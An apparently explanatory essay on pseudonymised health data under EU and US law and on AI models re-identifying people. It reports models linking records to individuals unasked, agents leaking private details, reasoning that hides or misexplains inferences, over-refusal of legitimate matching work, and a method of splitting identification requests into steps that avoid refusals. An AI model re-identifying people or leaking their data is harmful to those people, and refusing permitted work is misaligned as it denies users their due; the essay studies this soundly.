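The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular Español, according to the CJEU's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025). The SRB collected their comments and replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, as datenschutz notizen explains in *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement*. It then sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, and several people complained that the SRB had never told them about this. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which regulates the EU's own institutions, agreed with them. A lower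 court annulled the EDPS's decision, and the CJEU overturned that annulment.

The law firm Jones Day, in *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), identifies three findings:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data is not always personal data for the recipient.
- The duty to inform people applies when an organisation collects their data.

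The SRB therefore had to tell the shareholders about Deloitte even if Deloitte could never have identified them. The judgment interprets a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way as the GDPR, as Baker Botts points out in *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

Patient A's letter remains personal data for the clinic, which knows who she is. An independent research institute that receives the letter has to consider its own means of identifying her. The EDPB draft places two important limits on this.

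A company that processes data on someone else's behalf must judge whether the data is personal from that other party's perspective. If the clinic sends the letter to a chatbot provider that works on its instructions, the provider is handling personal data, even if it could not identify Patient A using its model. The letter is also personal data for the institute if the institute is reasonably likely to give it to someone who could identify Patient A.

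Publishing a record exposes it to the readers most able to identify the person it describes. In an earlier case, *OC v Commission*, an EU press release about alleged research fraud didn't name the scientist but mentioned that her father worked at the university concerned. The CJEU held that the assessment of whether she was identifiable had to consider investigative journalists, because the release was meant for the press. A tribunal that publishes a ruling about Patient A's compensation claim should expect investigative journalists to read it too.

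### Guidance that isn't final and a definition that may change

The EDPB adopted draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025, eight months before the judgment in *EDPS v SRB*. According to SCL's *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, the draft treats data as personal if the controller "or someone else" can link it to an individual. That test is too broad after the judgment, at least for a recipient with no realistic access to the key. The EDPB had said that the consultation would let it take account of new case law, and its list of guidelines marks the consultation on *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025) as closed. The EDPB's anonymisation draft does apply the judgment, and the consultation on that draft ran until 30 October 2026.

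Legislators may change the definition of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organisation that couldn't identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if a later recipient could. This would remove the draft's rule about passing data on, so an institute unable to identify Patient A could treat her letter as anonymous even if the next recipient might recognise her.

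The Commission would also gain the power to specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal. The EDPB and the EDPS oppose both changes, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Negotiations were still under way in the second half of 2026. Another firm, SKW Schwarz, wrote that the negotiations "focus (or have focused)" on the concept of personal data, which suggests that negotiators might already have dropped the new definition. The existing test applies until the EU adopts an amendment.

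### What regulators did about IQVIA

IQVIA, a multinational that analyses health data for drug companies, has tested the limits of the judgment in two countries.

In May 2026, CNIL, the French regulator, fined a company's French subsidiary €5 million (*Health data*, 2026). The company ran two databases, one supplied by about 14,000 pharmacies and the other by several thousand doctors. Relying on *EDPS v SRB*, it argued that the data was anonymous. CNIL disagreed because each patient had a unique code, the records were very detailed, and someone could identify patients by combining the records with public information. The doctors' database included marital status, number of children, diagnoses and sick leave. Before the judgment, the company had also never disputed that the data was personal, and it had applied for the permits that such data requires.

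The fine was for breaking the conditions of those permits and failing to inform patients. Inspectors visited four pharmacies, and none had told customers that their data went to IQVIA.

The French decision also considered insiders. Its example, described in PPC Land's *CNIL fines IQVIA €5M for health data warehouse breaches*, is an employee who knows a little about a relative and uses their normal access, without a secret key, to reconstruct the relative's full treatment history.

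In September 2026, Italy's data protection regulator fined IQVIA's Italian subsidiary €7 million over a database of about a million patients of 800 family doctors. According to the EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*, the regulator found that a permanent code let the company follow each patient over time. The code, combined with birth year, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and location data, made it possible to single patients out and potentially re-identify them by reasonable means. The database also held directly identifying information on about 3,370 patients. The data went back to 2001, according to the regulator's press release, which imgpress reprinted in *Dati sanitari* (2026). IQVIA reserved the right to appeal, as Quotidiano Sanità reports in *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

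A million patients comes to about 1,250 per doctor. Anyone who could tell which doctor a record came from would have fewer candidates than on Patient A's island. If a doctor's patients were spread evenly over 80 birth years, about eight would share a given birth year and sex, and one or two diagnoses would often be enough to tell them apart.

The Italian regulator had been stricter in an earlier case about another health-data company, THIN. Mondaq's *Did I Really Anonymize That Data* explains that THIN reduced birth dates to years, put heights and weights into broad bands, and had an outside company try to re-identify patients so that it could discard any risky data. The regulator still held that the data couldn't be anonymous while a code linked each patient's information together. That reasoning is hard to reconcile with a test based on likelihood, because a code can separate one patient's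 records from another's without helping anyone identify either patient. The case against IQVIA is stronger because it also relies on how much the records contain.

The Italian regulator also held IQVIA responsible for the data from the moment of collection. Software that IQVIA had commissioned extracted the records from doctors' computers, and the doctors received free practice-management software in return (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*). IQVIA has 120 days to comply if it wants to keep using the data. Alternatively, the doctors can anonymise the data themselves, so that IQVIA never receives the fuller records.

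### The American checklist

The point of de-identification is "legal rather than technical", writes Rijo (2026) in *Explaining de-identification*. Safe Harbor is a clear example. It is one of two methods in the privacy rule under HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and a hospital can follow it without estimating any probabilities. It has to remove 18 kinds of identifier belonging to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

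- names
- places smaller than a state, with an exception for parts of some ZIP codes
- dates other than years, and exact ages over 89
- phone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle and device identifiers
- web addresses and IP addresses
- biometric identifiers and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

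The list does not include diagnoses. It covers a job only if the job is distinctive enough to count as a unique characteristic. Guidance from the US health department gives the example of a patient described as the current president of a state university.

Under Safe Harbor, a hospital may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code if more than 20,000 people live in all the areas that share those digits. Otherwise it must replace them with 000. This threshold gives little protection to people with rare diseases. If Patient A lived in the smallest area that qualifies, the chance that she was the only woman in her forties there with the condition would be about 54%. The hospital may also give her exact age, and the chance that she was the only woman of that age there with the condition would be about 94%.

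The rule's second condition is that the hospital must have no actual knowledge that somebody could use the remaining information, alone or with other information, to identify the patient. The health department interprets "actual knowledge" as clear and direct knowledge. A hospital has such knowledge if it has been told that the recipient has a ready way to identify the patient, but not if it has only read studies about re-identification.

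Under the alternative method, expert determination, a person with suitable statistical expertise must conclude that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data and other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. This method has no checklist or numerical threshold. It is much closer to the European test because it depends on who will receive the record and what they could find out.

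Under HIPAA, a hospital may attach a code to a de-identified record so that it can trace the patient later, provided that it doesn't derive the code from information about the patient or disclose how to reverse it. In Europe, however, the record is still personal data for the hospital because the hospital can trace the patient, and regulators counted IQVIA's lasting codes against the company.

### Patient A on both sides of the Atlantic

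Suppose that the island is in the United States and a large hospital on the mainland applies the checklist to Patient A's letter. It could keep this much:

> Patient A is a 44-year-old woman with a condition that affects 1 person in 2,000. She teaches at a secondary school, and her brother died in a ferry accident in 2019.

The island has gone, but a web search for the accident would probably bring it back, along with the brother's name. (The critique of Safe Harbor by Jiang and colleagues at New York University concerns the same weakness.)

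Whether this version passes depends on what the hospital knows. The island's own doctor remembers the accident and could hardly deny knowing that the letter identifies her. A hospital that runs a million notes through a program may not know this, because nobody there has read the letter. The condition therefore protects Patient A least when her record is part of a bulk release.

The likely answers under each system are as follows.

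| Record and recipient | GDPR, for the recipient | Safe Harbor |
|---|---|---|
| Original pseudonymised letter, sent by the island's clinic to a research institute with web access | Personal data | Probably fails, because the clinic knows that it points to her |
| Checklist version, sent by a large hospital to the same institute | Personal data, because of the accident | Passes if the hospital has no actual knowledge |
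| "Woman in her forties, rural area, works in education", with the condition, from a national register | Possibly anonymous | Passes |
| "An adult with a long-term condition" | Anonymous for almost anyone | Passes |

Under the GDPR, the answer in the third row changes if the recipient knows the record came from the island's clinic. An expert making a determination could take this knowledge into account, but the checklist doesn't directly cover it.

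HIPAA also covers fewer organisations than the GDPR. It applies to most healthcare providers, to insurers and to companies that handle data for them, but not to a school that keeps an occupational health report in a teacher's employment file. The GDPR does cover the school. Once a record is properly de-identified, HIPAA doesn't forbid the recipient from trying to re-identify the patient, although a contract or another law might.

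### Does a four-dollar search count as "reasonably likely"?

An agent can now attempt to identify someone for $1 to $4, which strengthens the argument that re-identification is "reasonably likely" under Recital 26. The recital lists cost, time and technology as factors, and all three have moved in the attacker's favour. An afternoon of an investigator's time might once have counted as disproportionate effort for a single letter, but a few minutes and a few dollars can't. The EDPB draft already treats web searches and techniques that the recipient would have to pay someone else to carry out as possible means, and most offices now have a chat assistant that can do both.

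A record's legal status can also change without any change to the record itself. Under the draft, anonymous data becomes personal again if the risk is no longer insignificant. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation* (2026) mentions AI as a reason to reassess anonymised datasets periodically.

However, an inexpensive attempt to identify someone may fail. Under the draft, it matters whether a technique's answers are precise and reliable enough to distinguish the person. In the test on Google's search data, for example, most of the suggested matches were wrong. A letter about someone who can't be found online may remain anonymous to a distant stranger, even if the search costs little.

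The opposing case is that the law should consider whether a particular recipient can re-identify the person. digidata argues in *Context Is Not a Loophole* that patients gain nothing if lawful anonymisation becomes so unattractive that organisations keep using personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements. This argument is serious because, if the existence of a capable model somewhere made every detailed record personal data for everyone, a hospital would gain no legal benefit from removing the accident from a letter or choosing a recipient who works without web access.

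Contracts are the weakest part of this case. Under the draft, a contractual promise not to re-identify anyone can only complement technical measures, because the parties may change or ignore it. A legal prohibition counts for more, since people generally obey the law, unless there is evidence that nobody enforces it effectively. That exception could become important because if a researcher asks a model on their own laptop to identify Patient A, a regulator is unlikely to see any trace of it.

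The EDPB has sometimes seemed less wary of contracts. *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in a letter of May 2026 the board accepted anonymisation backed by contracts for Google search data that it called highly unique. The two positions may be compatible, since Google must also delete rare queries and break up each person's history, so the anonymisation doesn't depend on contracts alone. A clinic that sends out intact clinical letters with a signed promise lacks those additional safeguards.

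Restricting who receives a record doesn't necessarily stop a recipient from using what outsiders know. Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'* points out that a holder of genetic data can exclude relatives as recipients, but a recipient might still use the relatives' genetic information to identify someone. Similarly, Patient A's neighbours may never see her letter, but if one of them has written about the accident online, a recipient with a search-enabled agent can use what they wrote.

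The argument makes little difference for Patient A's original letter. A recipient with a browser could have identified her before language models existed, so the letter was already personal data. The argument matters more for long records with no striking detail, where a model can combine weak clues that a human reader would probably have ignored. The recipient-based test seems right for these records, if it accounts for the tools the recipient actually has. Under that test, the same letter could be anonymous in a secure environment with no web search but personal data on an office computer with a chat assistant.

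A custodian that publishes such a letter has to consider anyone who might read it, rather than a particular recipient, and Recital 26 requires it to allow for developments in technology. The custodian can reassess the risk periodically, as the EDPB recommends, but it can't recall the published copies.

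## Do models identify people when nobody asked them to?

Models sometimes identify people while doing other tasks, but the best measurements come from a single experiment with invented data. Suppose the school's office manager uploads Patient A's health report and the staff list, and asks only how much absence to plan for next year. The model doesn't need to match the report to a name, but the two files may be enough to do so. Ko and colleagues built a test called InferLink to measure how often models make such matches.

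### Two tables and three requests

Each InferLink case uses a pair of the invented ten-row tables described earlier, and one person appears in both. The tables share five columns. Three hold ordinary details, such as the kinds of product someone buys, and two hold rarer ones, such as an unusual number of refunds. Each table also has four columns of its own.

The team made 20 pairs of tables with clues about people's traits and habits, 20 with clues about times and places, and 20 with a mixture. They gave each model every pair with three requests, which makes 180 cases. In one pair, a shop has a database of its customers' orders and a log of anonymous reviews from another site. One of the reviewers is customer CUST-2847.

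| Request | What the user wants |
|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | To learn whether active reviewers spend more in the long run |
| Find any match | To detect fraud by checking whether any customers are also in the review log |
| Find this person | To find CUST-2847 in the review log, on suspicion of boosting the shop's ratings |

A case counted as a link if the model identified the shared person at any point in the conversation. Someone who picked one row from each table at random would be right once in a hundred tries.

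With the ordinary request, Claude 4.5 linked the shared person in 77% of cases, OpenAI's smaller o4-mini in 40% and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for any match, the rates rose to 92% for Claude 4.5 and 85% for GPT-5. GPT-5 could therefore usually find the match but seldom mentioned it unless asked.

Each rate of unasked linking is based on only 60 cases. GPT-5's rates were also higher in the study's preprint, at 25% to 45% depending on the clues, which was close to o4-mini's rates. The finding that Claude 4.5 made the most unasked links is therefore better established than GPT-5's low rate.

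### Did the analysis need a match?

Ko and colleagues call these unasked links a "silent risk", but they accepted a scenario only if answering the question required both tables. In the shop example, spending is in one table and reviewing is in the other, so an analyst comparing them customer by customer has to work out which reviewer is which customer. A model that identifies one reviewer as probably CUST-2847 may simply be attempting the analysis.

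It could also have compared groups without identifying anybody, for instance by checking whether the product categories with the most reviews also have the customers who spend the most. With ten rows in each table, neither method would produce a reliable result, and one matched customer can't show a correlation. The most helpful reply would probably be that the tables overlap too little to answer the question, which a model can say without identifying the overlapping customer.

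One test of whether a link is a fault is whether the user could have had a complete answer without it. The office manager's question about next year's absence can be answered with totals alone, so naming Patient A would be a fault. If the manager asks which staff folder the report belongs in, the model has to identify the patient to answer. Arranging cover is harder to classify, because the manager needs to know whose lessons to cover and when, but doesn't need the diagnosis beside the name.

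By this standard, some of Claude 4.5's 77% is a real fault and some is probably an artefact of the questions, but the published rates don't separate the two. On the study's project page, Ko and colleagues describe the high rates for explicit requests as a failure of safety guardrails. That seems too strong for a fraud check, where a shop may have a good reason and a legal right to compare its own records with a review log. They also say there that they don't consider all reasoning across sources harmful.

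The preprint says the series of messages in each case "elicits an identity hypothesis", so the wording of those messages matters too. If the last message in a case labelled ordinary nudged the model towards naming somebody, the match was less spontaneous than the label implies.

Every InferLink case also contains one correct match and no deliberate near-matches, which the team acknowledges is a simplification. Testing models on pairs of tables with nobody in common would show how often they link records that belong to different people. Adding near-matches would make the test more realistic for a village, where two sisters might share a surname, an employer and a hereditary condition.

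A user who wants a name can also avoid asking for one. In one method, Wen and Li had a model list the kinds of public work someone in the interviewee's profession would have, pick out the relevant details from the interview, and search for works that matched. To avoid refusals, they designed the steps so that none explicitly asked the model to identify anyone. Such a request can look the same to the model as an innocent one.

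### What a privacy instruction costs

The team then repeated the test with a standing instruction to protect privacy. Unrequested links fell from 77% to 7% for Claude 4.5, from 40% to 5% for o4-mini, and from 13% to zero for GPT-5.

The team also scored how well each model completed the task, with 1 as the best score. The preprint gives these averages before and after the instruction:

| Request | Claude 4.5 | o4-mini | GPT-5 |
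|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary analysis | 0.98 to 0.94 | 0.82 to 0.75 | 0.88 to 0.77 |
| Find any match | 1.00 to 0.83 | 0.66 to 0.56 | 0.90 to 0.84 |
| Find this person | 0.99 to 0.45 | 0.90 to 0.73 | 0.86 to 0.81 |

The largest fall is in Claude 4.5's score, from 0.99 to 0.45, when the user was looking for a particular person. Ko and colleagues attribute it to over-refusal, meaning that the model also turned down legitimate work. Part of the fall may come from following the instruction, since a model told not to match people can't complete a request to match one. But GPT-5 stopped almost all matching under the same instruction and still scored 0.81, so the scoring evidently gave credit for other parts of the job, which Claude 4.5 seems to have abandoned as well.

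The first row applies to the office manager. The instruction removed most of the links Claude 4.5 made without being asked and lowered its score on ordinary analysis by only 0.04 points. A school could reasonably accept that, though a fraud investigator would find the instruction a nuisance.

### Netflix, AOL and a research group of twelve

The study's other tests measure whether agents can identify someone when told to. In a plain-language summary, Ko and colleagues write that they gave the agents an old search log, a redacted interview or a chat session and asked who the person was. Only InferLink measures whether agents identify people without being asked.

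In the Netflix test described earlier, the team shifted the dates by up to three weeks and changed about half the ratings by one star. Given only two ratings, Claude 4.5 did worse than GPT-5 because it often left several candidates unresolved, while GPT-5 used small differences in the dates to choose one.

The AOL test used search histories that AOL released in 2006 without users' names. The team discarded histories in which people had searched for their own names, then chose 40 with repeated searches about the same places, jobs or interests. A Gemini agent with web access named ten people whose public details fitted the histories. It linked one history to a medical specialist through its searches for specialist medical websites, a local country club and school sports results. Some of the linked histories included searches about domestic violence and withdrawal from psychiatric medication.

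The team picked histories that were rich in clues, so ten out of 40 isn't an estimate for AOL's users generally. With no answer key, the researchers had to check each name against public records. They had the same difficulty with Anthropic's interviews, where an agent named six scientists. In one case, it could link a scientist's complaints about old computer code to a name.

Of these tests, the chat-log test comes closest to a small-community setting, and its answer was easier to confirm. The logs contained 1,916 ChatGPT sessions from the researchers' own group. A model excluded routine sessions, such as those about debugging code or correcting grammar, and selected 30 that seemed to carry a high privacy risk. The team replaced names, email addresses and file paths with placeholders, then gave the sessions to an agent that could search the web.

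The agent named one person. As described earlier, the user's role and research topic narrowed about 300 candidates to about ten. The team confirmed that the person named was a member of the group. At most twelve people could have written the logs, though the team didn't know how many of them had.

Masking names, addresses and file paths did not protect at least one person in a real set of chat logs, but this is very little evidence of how often that happens. Even if the 30 conversations were a random sample from 30 different people, one identification would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. In fact, the team had selected the conversations for risk, and several must have come from the same person. The members also worked in research, so their careers were easy to check online.

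The size of the group didn't help the agent directly, because nobody gave it a list of the twelve members. Once the agent had narrowed the search to ten candidates, it had roughly as many as a colleague would start with. If the whole group studies similar things, the research topic would be almost useless to that colleague, but a remark about a conference trip or a new baby might be enough to identify the person.

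### From an inference to an answer

InferLink records whether a model identified somebody during the conversation. But an inference can appear in several places before the answer, each visible to different people. Suppose Patient A's real name, Karin, is on the staff list that the office manager uploads.

| Where the inference surfaces | With the office manager's files | Who might see it |
|---|---|---|
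| Drawn | The report fits Karin far better than anyone else on the list | Nobody directly |
| Written in visible reasoning | The working shown with the answer includes "probably Karin" | The manager, and anyone with access to the saved chat |
| Searched on | The agent looks up Karin and the ferry accident | The search company |
| Stated | The answer, or an email the agent sends, names her | The manager, or whoever receives the email |

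Inferences that a model draws but does not express are the hardest to test. In *Claude knows who you are*, Stevens (2026) writes that Claude Opus 4.7 said it knew nothing about him but reliably named him from his writing. This is not necessarily concealment, since he recommends asking the model what it knows about him and who wrote the text in separate chats. In a chat without any of his writing, the model had nothing to infer from.

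A follow-up post, *Claude doesn't know who you are*, reports that the next version, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never correctly named the post's author. Commenters disagreed about whether the model could no longer identify people or Anthropic had trained it not to. One had seen the model's reasoning come suspiciously close to the right person before it answered that it had no idea. Another found that Opus 4.8 once identified them from 500 words but in a different attempt left them out of its first twenty guesses. These are anecdotes, but they illustrate why a test based only on answers may not distinguish a model that can't identify someone from one that won't.

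A model's visible reasoning only partly shows whether it identifies people unasked. In *Leaky Thoughts* (2025), researchers told models to use placeholders for private details in their reasoning, but the models still wrote out at least one real detail between 19% and 78% of the time. *Safer Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that reasoning step by step consistently made models repeat more of the personal data they had been given, and that no single filter worked best for every model. Both studies concern details already in the model's input, so it is unclear whether a name the model inferred would appear as often.

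A model may have identified someone even if its reasoning names no one, because models' explanations of how they reached an answer can be unreliable. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes how Claude Opus 4.7 named Piper as the most likely author of 125 unpublished words. Its explanations for such guesses were often nonsense. It justified one guess, about a film review, by claiming that effective altruists famously love the film, which Piper doubts.

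Piper asked the model for a name, but also mentions that many academics and industry researchers say a model identified them from a draft or partway through a chat. Nobody has counted these reports, and people are more likely to share a startling success than a failure. The model couldn't name Piper's friends who publish little under their own names. For one of them, it guessed two other members of the same online chat group, both close friends of hers. On the island, a similar wrong guess would name a neighbour.

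When a model searches the web based on an inference, its query reveals that inference to the search company, even if the user never sees it. *MosaicLeaks* (2026) tests this by giving a model only the web queries that a research agent has sent and asking what private company information they reveal, separately or together. An agent working on Patient A's letter might search for the ferry accident's victims, then the school's staff, then treatments for the rare condition. Each query is unremarkable, but together they could reveal a good deal about her. A discreet answer can therefore be misleading. For example, the models that Wen and Li tested withheld names that their searches had already found.

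Even the final message can reveal a private fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (2026) gives a model one outgoing message from an assistant and three guesses at a private fact about the person who sent it. A request for transport doesn't count as a private fact, but an illness that explains the request could. If the office manager's assistant tells a supply-teaching agency that the chemistry teacher flies to a specialist unit every month, the agency may guess the teacher's illness.

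### Newer models

Claude 4.5, o4-mini and GPT-5 all date from 2025, and there seems to be no published repeat of InferLink on models released since. Newer benchmarks mostly address the related question of whether an assistant passes on private information it comes across in the user's files. They rely on the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether it is appropriate to share information depends on the setting it came from and who receives it. For example, a doctor may share Patient A's diagnosis with a specialist but not with the head teacher.

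The most recent of these, *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gave 12 agents 936 office tasks involving email, calendars, shared documents and similar programs. None of the tasks included a request for private information or required it. In one example, someone in human resources asks for an update on a job candidate, and the agent sends the hiring manager details of the candidate's background check.

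| Model | Tasks with a leak |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% to 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37% to 45% |
| Kimi K3 | 88% to 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% |

The ranges show results for the same model in different agent programs. Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, and counting a leak in any of the five runs raised the rates by another 4 to 19 percentage points.

The rates are high partly because the team kept only tasks that had already made another agent leak. In *Capable but Careless*, a similar benchmark, Goel and Gurevych (2026) warn against reading such figures as estimates of harm to real users. These tasks also don't measure whether an agent would work out that an unnamed record belongs to a named person.

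The kinds of information the agents leaked are still relevant to Patient A. On average, they disclosed 17% of credit card details and 29% of US social security numbers, but 77% of booking details and 85% of personal preferences. They also tended to protect health information better than general personal details. An agent that behaves this way might keep Patient A's diagnosis out of an email but mention her monthly flight, which could let an islander work out who she is.

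## What should a model do when it could work out who someone is?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules on privacy, but it takes some interpretation to apply them to a letter with the name removed.

### What the developers have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Its privacy rule requires a model to refuse requests for private or sensitive details about a person, even when those details are already on the web. What counts as private depends partly on context. For example, a model should give a user the office number of Toronto's mayor but not the mayor's personal mobile number. Neither users nor the companies that build products on OpenAI's models can switch this rule off.

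If someone pastes in Patient A's letter and asks who she is, a correct answer would reveal private information by linking her name to her diagnosis. Each may look harmless on its own, because her name is on the school's staff page and the user already has the diagnosis.

OpenAI's rules also allow a model to translate, summarise or reformat sensitive text that the user supplies, even if the model shouldn't produce that text itself. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and the model returns the names, class years and phone numbers as a spreadsheet. OpenAI reasons that people gain little when a model rearranges content they already have. However, the model "should not create or infer missing parts of the user's disallowed content".

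On that reading, a model could summarise everything in Patient A's letter but could not fill in her name. This is an interpretation, because the same sentence forbids a model to correct instructions for harmful activities, and OpenAI may have been thinking of cases like an incomplete bomb recipe. But the reasoning also applies well to names, because a user who has the letter doesn't yet have the name.

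These rules come from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list updates in December 2025 and August 2026 and mention no change to either rule, but both updates included small edits that the notes don't describe. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target that the company's models don't yet fully meet.

Anthropic relies more on judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic generally prefers to give Claude good values and explain its reasons, and to use few strict rules. It asks Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties, which would include Patient A, as well as those of the people Claude works for. It also warns that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe. According to a University of Oxford commentary, privacy is among the document's ethical standards.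 These principles give Claude a reason to protect Patient A, but they don't settle what Claude should do with her letter.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to the people who use Claude. They may not unmask anyone from "anonymous or pseudonymous activity" in order to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm that person. They also may not misuse health data or obtain it without permission. The policy allows anonymised analysis and journalism unless they serve a banned purpose. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the current version took effect on 12 November and mostly clarifies existing rules.

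The ban on unmasking depends on the user's purpose. An islander who is curious about the letter isn't trying to harass anyone, so only the clause on health data would seem to apply. A model usually can't determine a user's purpose, so a rule about purposes is more useful for deciding whose account to close than how to answer.

### A default, and a way to test it

A model could follow this default whenever it receives a record without a name:

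- It does the task.
- It does not name the person or search for them.
- It adds no detail that would narrow the search.
- It tells the user when the record looks identifiable.

Contextual integrity, the idea behind the newer benchmarks on leaks by assistants, offers a way to test this. Under this theory, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, information should flow according to the norms of the setting it came from. A flow is defined by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow wrong.

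Suppose the clinic has sent Patient A's letter to an approved researcher, who gives it to a model.

| Flow | Terms | Does it fit them? |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A tells her doctor that grief keeps her awake | In confidence, for treatment | Yes |
| The clinic sends the letter to the researcher | For the study, without her name | Yes |
| The model gives the researcher a summary | The same | Yes |
| The model adds her name | The same | No |
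| An agent searches the web for the accident and the school | None agreed with the search company | No |
| The model warns that the letter looks identifiable | The same, and the warning helps the researcher keep to them | Yes |

The clinic removed the name as a condition of sharing the letter. A model that restores the name breaks that condition, even if it uses only public web pages. Everyone on the island knows about the brother's death, but they learned about it as neighbours, and none of them agreed to let a stranger use it to identify a patient.

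The theory is less useful where norms haven't settled, and people have had only a few years to form norms about chat assistants. The model also has to rely on the user's description of the setting, which may be false.

### "Summarise these notes"

The best answer is a full summary that calls her Patient A throughout. It should include the diagnosis, the job and the brother's death if the reader needs them, but not the model's guess about which island this is. Leaving out the death would deprive a doctor of useful information without protecting her privacy, because the whole letter is on the same screen.

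The user already has the data, which is a good argument for writing the summary and one that OpenAI also makes. It doesn't rule out all restraint, because a stranger doesn't have the patient's name and the model would be supplying it. An islander may already suspect who the patient is, but an answer from the model would make that suspicion look like a fact.

The summary usually doesn't need a warning. A social worker who summarises forty files a day will soon stop reading a warning that appears under every one. Askell and colleagues similarly worry that a rule that Claude must always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic could teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person it is helping.

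A warning is worth giving when the text is about to reach new readers, or when the user seems to think that it is anonymous. If the social worker asks for a version to send to a charity, two sentences are enough:

> The school and the ferry accident could identify this person to people who live nearby. You may want to leave them out of the charity's version.

### "Find patterns across the cohort"

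Suppose a researcher has 200 letters and wants to know whether bereaved patients sleep worse than others. The model should compare the groups and cite individual letters, by their labels, only where the researcher needs to check something. This doesn't require identifying anybody. In the experiment with paired tables, an instruction to protect privacy prevented most of the unrequested matches and did little harm to ordinary analysis.

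The model should take some care with small numbers. If three patients lost someone in the ferry accident and all three take sleeping tablets, the model can tell the researcher, who has the letters and could count the patients by hand. It should add that the figure is too small to publish.

Duplicates are harder to handle. Two letters with different labels may describe the same woman, so the researcher would count her twice. If the model identifies the two letters, it links the records and gives the researcher a fuller description of her than the clinic may have meant to release. It would be better for the model to mention that the set may contain duplicates and suggest that the clinic, which has the key, check for them.

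The default needs an exception for work such as outbreak tracing. Suppose a public health officer has four case notes without names that each mention a meal after a funeral, and asks where the patients caught the infection. If the model works out that all four were at the same meal, and in which hall, the patients become much easier to identify, but the officer's question can't be answered without those details. Nissenbaum's theory allows for such cases, since a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting, and controlling infections is one of the purposes of medicine. So the model should withhold identifying details only when the task doesn't need them. The officer will also want names to ring people, but the clinics that reported the cases can supply those.

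### "Who is this?"

The exception can't extend to the name itself. If it did, anyone could get a name by making it the task, and the default would forbid nothing. A good answer would be:

> I won't try to identify the person in this letter, because someone has removed their name. If you need to reach the person, the clinic that wrote the letter can help.

The model shouldn't offer a shortlist either, or describe the person in enough detail for the user to find them with one search, as some models did in the tests with interviews.

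A worried sister and a former husband with a grudge could type the same request. As OpenAI points out, a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use". It can't learn much by asking, since the former husband can claim to be the sister. In its section on illicit behaviour, OpenAI tells models never to decide whether to refuse by asking about intent.

A model's response to a request to name a patient shouldn't depend on why the user says they want the name. Askell and colleagues prefer judgement to rules, but they accept that firm rules make sense when people could otherwise gain from manipulating the model. This kind of request seems a clear example.

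The model would have a duty not to guess even if every user were honest. A model that is right nine times in ten will put the wrong name on 100 letters out of 1,000. Each of those names could start a false rumour like the one about Ms Lund. Adding "probably" doesn't help much, because people tend to drop that word when they repeat the name.

#### When the user already has a guess

Refusals can also leak information. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is an even chance that Patient A is Karin, and asks the model whether it is her. If the model declines 90% of the time when a guess is right but only 30% of the time when it is wrong, a refusal changes the odds to

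0.9 : 0.3 = 3 : 1,

and the neighbour is now 75% sure. A refusal gives nothing away only if it is equally likely for right and wrong guesses. OpenAI has a similar rule for confidential material, under which a refusal should neither confirm nor deny what the material contains.

The model can't safely correct wrong guesses either. If the school has only two women in their forties, "No, it isn't Ms Lund" identifies the other one. The model therefore can't clear Ms Lund's name, but it can tell every user who offers a guess that such guesses are often wrong and that repeating a name could hurt someone who has nothing to do with the letter. "I won't try to identify them" is also a better reply than "I have no idea", which may be untrue.

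Warnings can leak information in the same way. If a model warned only about records in which it had recognised someone, an attacker could infer from a warning that the person was identifiable. The model should instead base its warnings on the content of the record, such as a rare condition, a small population or a dated event, whether or not it has recognised anyone. Even then, a warning may encourage an attacker a little. That risk seems small for Patient A, since anyone who reads her letter can see that it mentions the ferry accident.

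#### When a refusal could cost something

Suppose a teacher reads an anonymous pupil survey in which a child describes being hit at home, and asks the model which pupil wrote it. The teacher has a far better reason to ask than most people who want to identify someone. But if the model guesses and the school contacts the wrong family, the child who wrote the answer is still in danger, and staff may think they have dealt with the abuse.

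The model should treat the message as urgent. It can help the teacher write to the school's safeguarding lead straight away and ask whoever ran the survey whether they can trace the response. If they can't, the safeguarding lead can decide whether to try to identify the pupil, using what staff know about the class. The drawback of a rule against guessing is that nobody may manage to identify the pupil, even though the model would have guessed right.

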